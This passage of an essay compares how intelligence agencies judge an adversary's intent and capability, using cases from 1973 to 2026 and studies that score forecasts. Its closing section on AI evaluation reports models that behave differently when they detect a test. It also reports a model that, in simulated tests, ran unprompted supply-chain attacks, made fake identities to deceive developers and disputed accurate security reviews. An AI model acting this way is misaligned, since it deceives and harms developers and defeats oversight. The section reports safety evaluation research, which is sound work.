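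By July the agencies had changed their answer to that question. The American and Israeli attacks had killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba had succeeded him. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported that the agencies now believed the new leader wanted a warhead that could fit on a long-range missile. Andrei Mamaev (2026), summarising a New York Times article for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, wrote that the father had opposed building nuclear weapons, according to the same intelligence. If so, the attacks removed a leader who had been restraining Iran, and they may have given his successor a stronger reason to want a bomb.

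The reports also said that Iran had moved centrifuges into a fortified underground site and sent ground forces to protect it. These moves are weak evidence of a decision to build a bomb, because a government that had just lost its other plants to bombing and feared an Israeli raid would make them whether or not it planned to build one. The agencies may have much better evidence that they have not released, such as reports of what Mojtaba Khamenei has ordered. A leader can also want a warhead without ordering one, as Saddam did during his last twelve years in power.

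## Attacks and alarms in which intent was misjudged

In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq had weapons it had already destroyed. Before a surprise attack, analysts more often know something about the enemy's forces but wrongly doubt that the enemy will use them. Israel's analysts made this mistake in October 1973 and again in October 2023, before Hamas attacked from Gaza. In 2022 Western agencies disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and most of them overrated the Russian army. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence spent years looking for signs of a nuclear attack that no Western government was planning.

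### Israel in 1973

Israel knew a good deal about the armies that attacked it on 6 October 1973. According to the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, Israel's foreign intelligence service passed on hundreds of reports in 1972 and 1973 about new equipment for the Egyptian and Syrian forces, many of them authentic documents. On the eve of the war, the service reported that Egypt's first objective was to advance ten kilometres east of the Suez Canal. Israeli analysts could also see that the forces on both fronts were larger than ever.

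They explained these forces away because of a belief about Egyptian intentions that Israelis came to call "the conception." They thought Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on the ground, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. The belief had once been well founded, since Egyptian leaders had insisted on having this air power first, but President Sadat dropped the condition late in 1972.

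The conception was an estimate of intent based on a capability, and both parts were out of date. Egypt had acquired bombers with air-to-surface missiles, and Scud missiles that might deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities. Sadat was also planning a limited war for political gains, in which his army would advance ten kilometres under the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles and so would not need to destroy Israel's airfields first.

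On 5 October, Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. At about 4.30 the next morning its director reported, based on new information, that Egypt and Syria would attack at 18.00. They attacked at about 14.00, before Israel could call up its reserves in an orderly way.

The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated for the Israeli cabinet, blamed the analysts' stubborn attachment to the conception. They had interpreted the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like earlier ones. The commission also criticised the director of military intelligence for promising the army, without grounds, that he could always give enough warning of an all-out war to mobilise the reserves. The army had relied on this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The commission thought the chief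 of staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and a large one by 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

That last judgment is close to the capabilities doctrine that Kehm defended. It sets a lower standard for the analysts than the criticism of the conception does, because a commander could have acted on it without knowing what Sadat had decided. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports testimony to the commission that at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers were also unaware of the attack two days beforehand. An Israeli spy among them would probably have believed, and reported, that the preparations were an exercise.

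Some Israelis think the commission was unfair to the analysts. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that the analysts held flexible working assumptions, as everyone must, and that an assumption is not a dogma just because it turns out to be wrong. Analysts do need such assumptions. But although the head of research told the commission he had been willing to reassess the conception, the commission found that his department's papers never departed from it.

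### Ukraine in 2022

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, anyone with access to commercial satellite photographs could follow the build-up. The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security's *Behavior Over Mind* lists fuel and ammunition stocks, bridging equipment and medical supplies that Russia had moved closer to the border. The medical supplies included blood, which spoils within weeks in storage, so an army that only wants to look threatening has little reason to send much of it to the front. Like the field hospitals in the 1950 example, the blood should have been treated as stronger evidence of intent than more tanks.

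American and British agencies judged that President Putin meant to invade Ukraine, and their governments said so publicly, which was unusual. Several European services doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right, and that the French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February and had to leave by road.

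The French services were right that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses, but they wrongly assumed that Putin saw this too, much as Kent's analysts could not believe in 1962 that Khrushchev would make a mistake. Many American officials judged Putin's intentions correctly but shared much of his optimism about the Russian army, and some expected Kyiv to fall within days. Russian forces failed to take the capital and withdrew from the area around it by early April 2022.

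No government has published an inquiry into these estimates on the scale of the Agranat Commission's. *Blind Spots* (White, 2024), a paper for the US intelligence agencies' own university, finds that the United States anticipated Putin's intentions and tracked his forces "with stunning precision" but failed to understand how determined Ukrainians were to resist. It connects this failure with Afghanistan in 2021, where American estimates of how long the government would survive ranged from weeks to years. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said nobody had foreseen that an army of that size would collapse in 11 days.

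The will to fight falls partly under capability and partly under intention. A soldier's decision to stay at his post is an intention, and the invader's net capability depends on it. An analyst who counts only equipment is therefore assuming something about what the defenders will do. Smith complained in the 1950s that intelligence agencies could not estimate how well American forces would resist, and his complaint applies to friendly forces generally.

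White blames the way the US government works. Policymakers ask about weapons and foreign leaders, so the agencies study those. He wants the agencies to start long-term research on populations and armies before anyone asks for it. This seems sensible, but his cases do not suggest a simple correction, because the estimates erred in both directions. The United States overestimated the Iraqi army's willingness to fight in 1991 and the Afghan army's in 2021, and underestimated Ukraine's in 2022. Ukrainian resolve also explains only part of the 2022 misjudgment. Russian units ran short of fuel, and many of their soldiers learned very late that they were going to war. Secrecy helped to conceal Putin's intention to invade, but it probably also made his army less capable of doing so.

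### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence obtained an early version of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and a more detailed one in May 2022. The plan, which Israel called Jericho Wall, was for a mass assault on the army division around Gaza and on nearby towns, and the document mentioned a force of 4,000. Most senior officers who discussed it thought Hamas was using the plan to develop its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon. They prepared for much smaller raids. According to Israel National News, the army assumed in November 2022 that Hamas could invade with about 70 men.

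The Israeli military thought Hamas did not want a war before the October 7 attack. An army review described in The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* found that the military had believed the 2021 fighting in Gaza had deterred Hamas, and that better living conditions there would make an attack less likely. Officers considered rockets the main danger. They relied on a border fence designed to contain riots and delay small raids, and had cut the number of troops behind it.

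Each mistaken belief made the other harder to correct. If Hamas could not cross the fence in force, its plan was a fantasy and weak evidence of its aims. If Hamas was deterred, finding out whether it could cross the fence was not urgent. Under Singer's formula, such errors multiply. About 5,600 men took part in the invasion, 80 times as many as the army had assumed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the army also put the chance of an attack in a given year at 1 per cent when it was really 20 per cent. If the harm grew in proportion to the number of attackers, the army would have underestimated the threat by a factor of 80 × 20, or 1,600.

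A few junior people disagreed. On 19 September 2023, the signals intelligence unit issued a dossier warning that Hamas was training for a large invasion and had studied how to hold hostages, according to Fabian's *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF*. One of the unit's sergeants, known as V., told several officers that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper," in an email quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute. The division's intelligence officer, whom the army dismissed in 2026, called her warnings "completely imaginary."

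The army had also set up red teams that September to question the belief that Hamas was deterred, but they largely agreed with it. Competitive analysis helps little when the second team shares the first team's assumptions, which is the opposite of the problem with Team B.

On 7 October the attackers broke through the fence in 114 places, according to the army's count, reported in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage.

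The Israeli army published its main conclusions about the October 7 attack in February 2025. Senior officers had underestimated both the capabilities and the intentions of Hamas, according to an official summary reported in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Days later, the domestic security agency, Shin Bet, released its own findings. It had received Hamas's attack plan twice but never made it a "reference threat," a scenario the agency uses to direct intelligence collection, according to Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025). Without one, nobody connected the weak signs of that summer. A panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries. Lappin's *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (2025) reports the panel's finding that the surprise did not come from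 a lack of information.

These findings are persuasive about how the army handled the plan, and some of the faults are clear even without hindsight. Some officers who read the plan in the year before the war did not know that Israel had first found it in 2018, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on it for years. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he did not learn of it until after the attack.

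It is much less clear whether better analysts could have predicted the date. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Hamas considered carrying out the plan in May 2021, and later intelligence suggests that it came close in the springs of 2022 and 2023. An analyst with perfect knowledge of Hamas's intentions might therefore have raised three false alarms before the attack. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drafted the plan, reportedly opposed using it because Israel's response would devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas, but his leaders overruled him. Israeli analysts who thought an invasion would be ruinous for Hamas had thus reached the same conclusion as the man who planned it.

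The security services or people they appointed conducted all of these inquiries, which did not examine the government. A separate army inquiry into Jericho Wall, led by General Roni Numa, had not finished by July 2026. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*, Numa says of the army: "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." In November 2026 the Israeli parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill for an independent state commission. The commission would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war onwards, according to Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*.

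### The Soviet search for signs of an attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered them, together with military intelligence, to watch for signs of it. The programme's name, RYaN, came from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Soviet leaders knew roughly what American forces could do, and some of it was frightening, especially the short flight time of the Pershing II missiles that the United States began deploying in West Germany in November 1983. The KGB had a computer model that expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. A later American review reported that the KGB considered 60 per cent a safe minimum and that the model gave about 45 per cent in 1984. The model measured only relative strength, but KGB officers used it to judge how likely an attack was.

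RYaN relied on signs of preparation as evidence of intent, such as lights burning late in government offices and blood drives. Moscow told its London officers to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them.

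A later version of the list had 292 indicators. If each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about 15 will appear in such a week on average. An officer who reports the indicators he sees without saying how common they are in peacetime will always seem to have evidence of an attack.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, and according to American records released in 2021, the preparations included nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Germany, noticed the activity and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. The exercise ended, and so did the Soviet alert.

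American officials have disagreed ever since about what the Soviets believed that week. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and were largely feigning alarm. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had proposed the Team B exercise, called that judgment overconfident. It thought the fear had probably been real, and that the United States might unknowingly have put relations "on a hair trigger." The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Warsaw Pact archives show no panic and that RYaN barely functioned in 1983.

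The aircraft alert is fairly strong evidence that some commanders took the possibility of an attack seriously enough to prepare for it. It is weaker evidence of what the men in the Kremlin believed, because a cautious general might order the same precautions during any exercise that could disguise an attack. Both sides in the dispute may be right if Soviet leaders had a lasting fear of an American first strike, as many told Hines, but did not expect one that week. The 1984 American estimate could still have done harm, because readers who thought the alarm was propaganda had no reason to be careful about the next exercise.

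### Planning against behaviour

After 2023 many Israelis concluded that their country should stop relying on judgments about what its enemies want. The army's review recommended removing threats on the border instead of seeking temporary quiet. Hanan Shai, a former officer, told Lappin that the army had followed a doctrine of deterrence when it should have prepared for decisive victory, and that explaining the situation is the commander's job, not the job of intelligence.

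The review still gives weight to intent, however. It says that Israel was wrong to "manage the conflict" with an enemy that had declared its aim of destroying Israel, which implies that officers should take declared intentions more seriously.

Gabi Siboni and Ivan Barbato, writing for the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security, propose a more careful rule. Analysts should begin with behaviour that takes substantial resources and is hard to reverse, such as long training programmes and the movement of supplies, and give more weight to signs that agree across independent sources. They should treat intent as a hypothesis to test against this evidence, and state in advance what would change their minds. Siboni and Barbato acknowledge that exercises and feints can deceive, but argue that a deceiver will struggle to keep up such resource-intensive behaviour for long.

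Their rule would have helped in 2022, and probably in 2023, when Hamas was rehearsing the capture of Israeli bases and towns. Its requirement to say what would disprove a judgment would have helped in all four cases. But behaviour has to be interpreted, and Hamas had also shown restraint. Between 2021 and 2023 it stayed out of rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza.

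Siboni and Barbato also write that when an actor commits resources to making an attack feasible, "capability itself becomes a strategic commitment." Soviet officers could have applied this reasoning to the Pershing missiles, which were expensive, politically hard to withdraw and consistent with a general American build-up. RYaN was an attempt to judge intent from observable preparations. Many of the preparations it recorded took too few resources to meet Siboni and Barbato's standard, but those that most worried Soviet leaders did meet it.

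Planning against capabilities alone can also mislead. Before October 2023 Israel gave priority to Iran and to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, both of which had far more powerful weapons than Hamas. Ranking the three by capability would have supported that order and misled Israel, as it would have misled the United States in Korea. Israel could not have kept its reserves mobilised against all three, because reservists make up much of its workforce.

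False alarms also do harm. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its readiness when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Israel's director of military intelligence thought war unlikely, and none came, which probably made him more confident in his judgment that autumn. Russia also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrew some of them.

Suppose an enemy attacks in one month out of 100, and that a certain kind of build-up appears in 90 per cent of the months with an attack and 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 months there will be 10 attacks, nine of them preceded by a build-up, and 99 build-ups without an attack. A government that responds to every build-up will be wrong 11 times out of 12, but responding may still be right. If an alert costs 1 unit and prevents 50 units of losses when an attack comes, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 2 per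 cent, and after a build-up that chance is about 8 per cent. A full mobilisation that costs 20 units for the same benefit would not be worthwhile, and repeated false alarms may make people take later alerts less seriously.

The sensible course is to take cheap precautions against capabilities and reserve expensive ones for cases where there is also evidence of intent. In 1973 Israel could have written a defence plan that did not depend on early warning. In 2023 it could have planned for the attack described in Jericho Wall and put more companies on the border. It could have taken these steps without knowing the date of an attack or preparing for everything an enemy might do.

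### The cases nobody investigates

Governments appoint commissions after disasters, but they rarely investigate when a military exercise turns out to be only an exercise or a plan of attack is never carried out. The record of inquiries therefore contains far more analysts who wrongly expected calm than analysts who were right to expect it.

Studying only failures makes it hard to learn what causes them. In a hypothetical set of 100 tense periods, five end in a surprise attack. Analysts held on to their established view of the enemy in all five, but also in 90 of the 95 that ended quietly. A commission that studies only the five will find the same fault every time, even though it was almost as common when the analysts were right. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the army's first three findings about 2023 matched the Agranat Commission's. This may mean that Israel failed to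 learn, but some resemblance is to be expected between any two inquiries into surprise attacks.

The same selection affects which dissenters people remember. V. is well known because she was right. Judging whether officers should have believed her requires knowing how often other sergeants had sent equally urgent warnings that came to nothing, and the inquiries have not published that count.

Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If a warning leads a government to mobilise and the enemy then calls off the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. The American warnings about Ukraine are counted as a success only because Russia invaded anyway.

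Inquiries are most reliable about faults that did not depend on what happened next. The Israeli director of military intelligence could not have guaranteed warning, as he had promised, even if Egypt had stayed at peace. The officers who read the Jericho Wall plan in 2022 needed to know its history whether or not Hamas ever used it. It is harder to show from surprise attacks alone that analysts should have been more suspicious of the enemy, because more suspicion would have improved the estimate in every one of those cases but would have made it worse in Moscow in 1983.

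## What archives and scored forecasts show about estimates of intent

Commissions mostly study estimates that ended in disaster. Researchers have also used records from more ordinary years to find out what evidence officials rely on when they judge an adversary's aims and how often intelligence forecasts come true.

### What officials might look at

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term aims in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration from 1985 to 1988. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She sorted the judgments by whether the observer thought the adversary was expansionist, opportunistic or content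 with the status quo.

She then tested rival explanations of what changes an observer's mind. Her 2014 book includes the explanation about military doctrine, according to Global Policy's *Book Review*.

| Explanation | What observers look at | When they should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The size of the adversary's forces, compared with their own | When those forces grow or shrink |
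| Military doctrine | Whether the adversary plans to fight offensively or defensively | When the doctrine changes |
| Behaviour | Costly acts other than arming, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty | When the adversary acts |
| Selective attention | Leaders: signs they already believe in, and vivid personal experience. Agencies: whatever they know best, usually military forces | Leaders: after a vivid experience or a sign they find credible. Agencies: when their count of the forces changes |

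An arms treaty can help to separate the capabilities and behaviour explanations. The signature itself should reassure observers who judge by behaviour, but those who judge by capabilities should feel reassured only once they expect or see a real cut in weapons. Yarhi-Milo also checked the reasons officials gave in their papers, because an opinion can change at the same time as an arsenal but for a different reason.

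### What leaders and agencies relied on

The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Hitler three times in September 1938. After the first meeting he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but also "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." Some of his ministers thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. The military chiefs of staff judged the danger mainly by how far Germany had rearmed. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939. This case is weak evidence about how intelligence agencies think, as Yarhi-Milo partly concedes, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the chiefs' job was to assess military strength.

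In February 1978 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave him a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet military forces. Brzezinski soon concluded that Soviet intervention in Africa was part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw only opportunism. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and believed they understood each other, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Vance still thought the invasion was an aberration. The intelligence agencies reasoned differently from all three men, writing in a 1978 estimate that Soviet assertiveness would probably last as long as Soviet leaders saw their own strength growing and the West's declining. Agencies that rated Soviet forces more highly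 also expected more aggression.

By the Moscow summit of May 1988, President Reagan was saying that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era." Gorbachev did not announce his troop cuts until six months later, so they cannot explain the change. Reagan had been impressed by the missile treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but he also repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their meetings. He was also pleased when people on lists he had given Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union, a gesture an aggressor could easily have made. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, knew of the same concessions and did not change his mind. The intelligence agencies kept describing Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned that the Warsaw Pact might launch an unprovoked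 attack on western Europe.

The capabilities explanation fits the agencies in these cases but not the leaders, who seldom cited the adversary's weapons as their main evidence of its aims. The behaviour explanation fits the leaders better but does not show why Carter and Vance interpreted the same invasion so differently. Yarhi-Milo concludes that selective attention fits best. It is also the most flexible explanation, since a historian can nearly always find some earlier belief or striking experience that explains what a leader decided. She acknowledges that it cannot predict when a given leader will change his mind, only which leaders are likely to do so more readily than others.

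She also found that the American agencies sometimes reasoned in a circle. They used assumptions about Soviet aims to project Soviet forces, then treated the projected forces as evidence of Soviet aims. This is worse than counting the same aircraft twice, as in the example of Singer's formula, because some of the projected aircraft did not exist.

### Why the archives do not settle who was right

Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not assess whose judgments were correct. That would have required establishing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders really intended, which is hard even with interviews like those Hines conducted.

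Similar kinds of evidence led to very different results. Chamberlain trusted his impression of Hitler and was disastrously wrong, while Reagan trusted his impression of Gorbachev and seems to have been largely right. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, warned in 1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in eastern Europe, partly because of German speeches and writings that many theorists would dismiss as cheap talk. Counting weapons led the British chiefs to expect war too late and probably helped make American estimators slow to notice that the Cold War was ending. These three cases were chosen to show how people reason, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for any of these methods.

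Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, said he had to accept that a president who had just met Brezhnev might understand him better than the analysts did. Carter did have information they lacked, but his confidence after the Vienna summit in June 1979 lasted only until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Meeting an adversary may therefore increase a leader's confidence in his judgment more than it improves that judgment.

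### The search for a batting average

Finding out who is usually right requires comparing many judgments with what happened. Abbot Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, recalled trying to do this for the American estimates and finding it "impossible." Smith, who had been Kent's deputy for 14 years, reckoned that the estimates written since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them so easy that getting 95 per cent right would be nothing to boast about. Many others concerned what would follow "if" something happened, and it never did. Even the Cuba estimate was hard to score. Smith pointed out that it contained no explicit statement that the Soviets would "probably" not send missiles, though he admitted that the text as a whole left that impression.

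He also wondered how to score a forecast when analysts had called an event probable, meaning a chance of about 60 per cent, and it did not happen. There is no good way to score one such forecast, but a hundred can be scored by checking whether about 60 of the events occurred.

Smith was partly replying to Senator Thomas Dodd, who had told the Senate that the agencies were unimpressive at estimating adversaries' "intentions and plans." Smith's best evidence was a list of weapons and other technical advances the agencies had foreseen. In March 1957, for example, they estimated that the Soviets could put a satellite into orbit by the end of the year, and Sputnik flew in October. But the reply left much of Dodd's complaint unanswered, because most of the successes on the list concerned what Soviet engineers could achieve and when. On intentions, Smith conceded that the agencies had been wrong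 about the Cuban missiles and had forecast too few Soviet ICBMs. He also acknowledged that no National Intelligence Estimate had forecast the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, although other intelligence papers had called them possible.

The agencies had tried grading their own estimates between 1955 and 1962. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio 2016) describes nearly 150 of these "validity studies." Most rated an estimate's main conclusions as sound, but they gave no percentages, and Marchio found no standard criteria for the grades. A 1958 study covered more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union. Its author identified "three truly serious" errors: the agencies had failed to foresee the changes in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the upheavals in eastern Europe in 1956 and the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955. He noted that the most important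 errors were all political and came from a reluctance to expect change.

This is the strongest evidence in the early record that intent is harder to judge than capability, but it is weak. Poles and Hungarians began the 1956 upheavals, so the failure to foresee them was not mainly a misreading of Soviet plans. The review also dates from 1958, before anyone could score the forecasts of hundreds of Soviet bombers and missiles for 1959 to 1961. Those forecasts turned out to be among the worst the agencies ever made.

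The agencies abandoned the validity studies, probably in late 1962. According to *Assessing estimative accuracy*, the American intelligence community has never systematically evaluated the accuracy of its estimates. That claim seems fair if "systematically" means with numbers and consistent rules.

### The Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa had made for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10 in the internal drafts of their reports, which made scoring much easier. Outside experts then recorded what had happened.

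The main measure was the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent.

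Mandel and Barnes also measured calibration. If an analyst is well calibrated, events he calls 75 per cent likely happen about 75 per cent of the time. The Canadian forecasts missed this standard by about 13 percentage points on average, nearly always because the analysts were underconfident. Events they thought likely happened more often than they had said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident about hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. The political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had been overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that intelligence analysts are more careful because they have to defend each forecast to sceptical managers and readers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the analysts who wrote the 2002 Iraq estimate also faced review and were badly overconfident.

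Mandel and Barnes cut the average error to less than 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme after the event, for example by changing 75 per cent to 90. The same rule changes 10 per cent to zero. One forecast they quote gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The correction improves the average score, but a government would be unwise to treat that one-in-ten chance as zero.

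Smith's objection about easy questions partly applies here too. The analysts did better on questions that experts rated as easier, but they also did well on the harder ones. Vagueness was a bigger problem. About one in six forecasts had no number, and about a fifth of the rest were too unclear to score. When Mandel and Barnes included these forecasts with neutral values, the Brier score rose only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

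### Later scoring studies

In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 more forecasts. They could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts were again very well calibrated and underconfident. Forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgments were as accurate as the others, which is evidence that easy background statements had not inflated the scores.

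Evidence from the United States is thinner. The method in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* was tried on ten unclassified products, including the published key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates, and the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared intelligence reports with a market in which intelligence officers bet on events. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, they asked analysts to read each report and estimate the probability it implied. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that these estimates closely followed the analysts' own opinions. If so, the comparison may partly have measured the accuracy of those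 opinions rather than that of the reports.

### What a separate test of intent would need

None of these studies scores judgments of intent separately from judgments of capability. Mandel and Barnes classified forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience, but not by whether they concerned capability or intent. They also did not score conditional forecasts, which made up 15 per cent of the judgments in the Canadian reports and would include statements about what a state would do if attacked. An agency may have made the comparison in secret, but the published scores cannot show whether analysts are worse at judging intent than capability.

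A researcher could start with the Canadian forecasts and have two people who did not know the outcomes label each one as a judgment of capability, intent or both. The "both" group would probably be large, because it would include forecasts of future forces, like Team B's forecast for the Backfire bomber.

The researcher would then have to allow for how often each kind of event happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks follow 2 per cent of the forecasts about intent, and that an analyst always says 2 per cent. His Brier score is about 0.02, which looks superb although he has never told a dangerous month from a safe one. Another analyst forecasts weapons tests, half of which take place, and scores 0.15. A fairer measure compares each analyst with someone who knows only the average:

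skill = 1 − (analyst's Brier score ÷ Brier score from always giving the average)

The first analyst's skill is 0, and the second's is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. Measuring skill at forecasting attacks would take many forecasts, since at this rate 1,000 forecasts would include only about 20 attacks. The two groups would also need to cover similar time frames, because forecasting weapons five years ahead is harder than forecasting war next month.

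The hardest part of testing estimates of intent would be deciding what counts as the right answer. If a state does not attack, it may have had no wish to, or the forecast may have prompted measures that deterred it. A researcher could limit the test to actors known to have the means to attack, and could record any response to the warning. That would test forecasts of behaviour, but scoring a claim about a current plan would require captured records or opened archives, which may not become available for decades.

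Intent is sometimes easier to check than capability. A historian with the right Iranian papers could one day check the American judgment of 2025 that Iran's leader had not authorised a bomb. The estimate of how many months Iran would need to build a bomb can be tested directly only if Iran tries to build one.

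## Evidence of what AI systems tend to do

A researcher testing estimates of a state's intentions has few cases and cannot rerun any of them. An AI developer can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times and count what it does. Developers and regulators still have to decide how much weight to give these counts. They can often show that a model can do something dangerous, but a model that behaves well in tests may not keep doing so once people use it for real work.

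### Capability tests and propensity tests

A capability test checks whether an AI system can do something when someone instructs or trains it to. A propensity test measures how often the system does it unprompted. Propensity is how often a system behaves in a given way under given conditions when it is able to. It corresponds to intention in the conditional sense, but an evaluator can measure it without deciding whether the system has plans or wishes.

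The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires some developers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The requirement is in the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies to developers of models that could pose risks to society as a whole. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. The code's appendix lists the ability to evade human oversight as a capability and "lawlessness" as a propensity, according to the law firm BCLP. A model could have that ability without being prone to lawlessness, and a developer who tested only for the ability would not know whether the model had the propensity.

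Some AI models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, identifies this as a difficulty in testing for either capabilities or intentions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a good example of a capability test in December 2026. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told models to take control of its research part, without telling them how. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

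One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability. Twelve in a row also suggest that it is reliable, since a model with a success rate below about 78 per cent would do that less than 5 per cent of the time. Failures are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. AISI pointed out that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve results, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only what it could not do with that set-up.

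AISI's cyber range test measured something closer to gross than net capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the intrusion, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services from the start. British cyber officials warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

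### The simulated supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, an intruder corrupts software that other people will install. AISI tested whether models would do this without being asked. It gave them difficult cybersecurity problems in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no attack could reach a real system.

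GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI ran the tests without the filters that normally block such activity.

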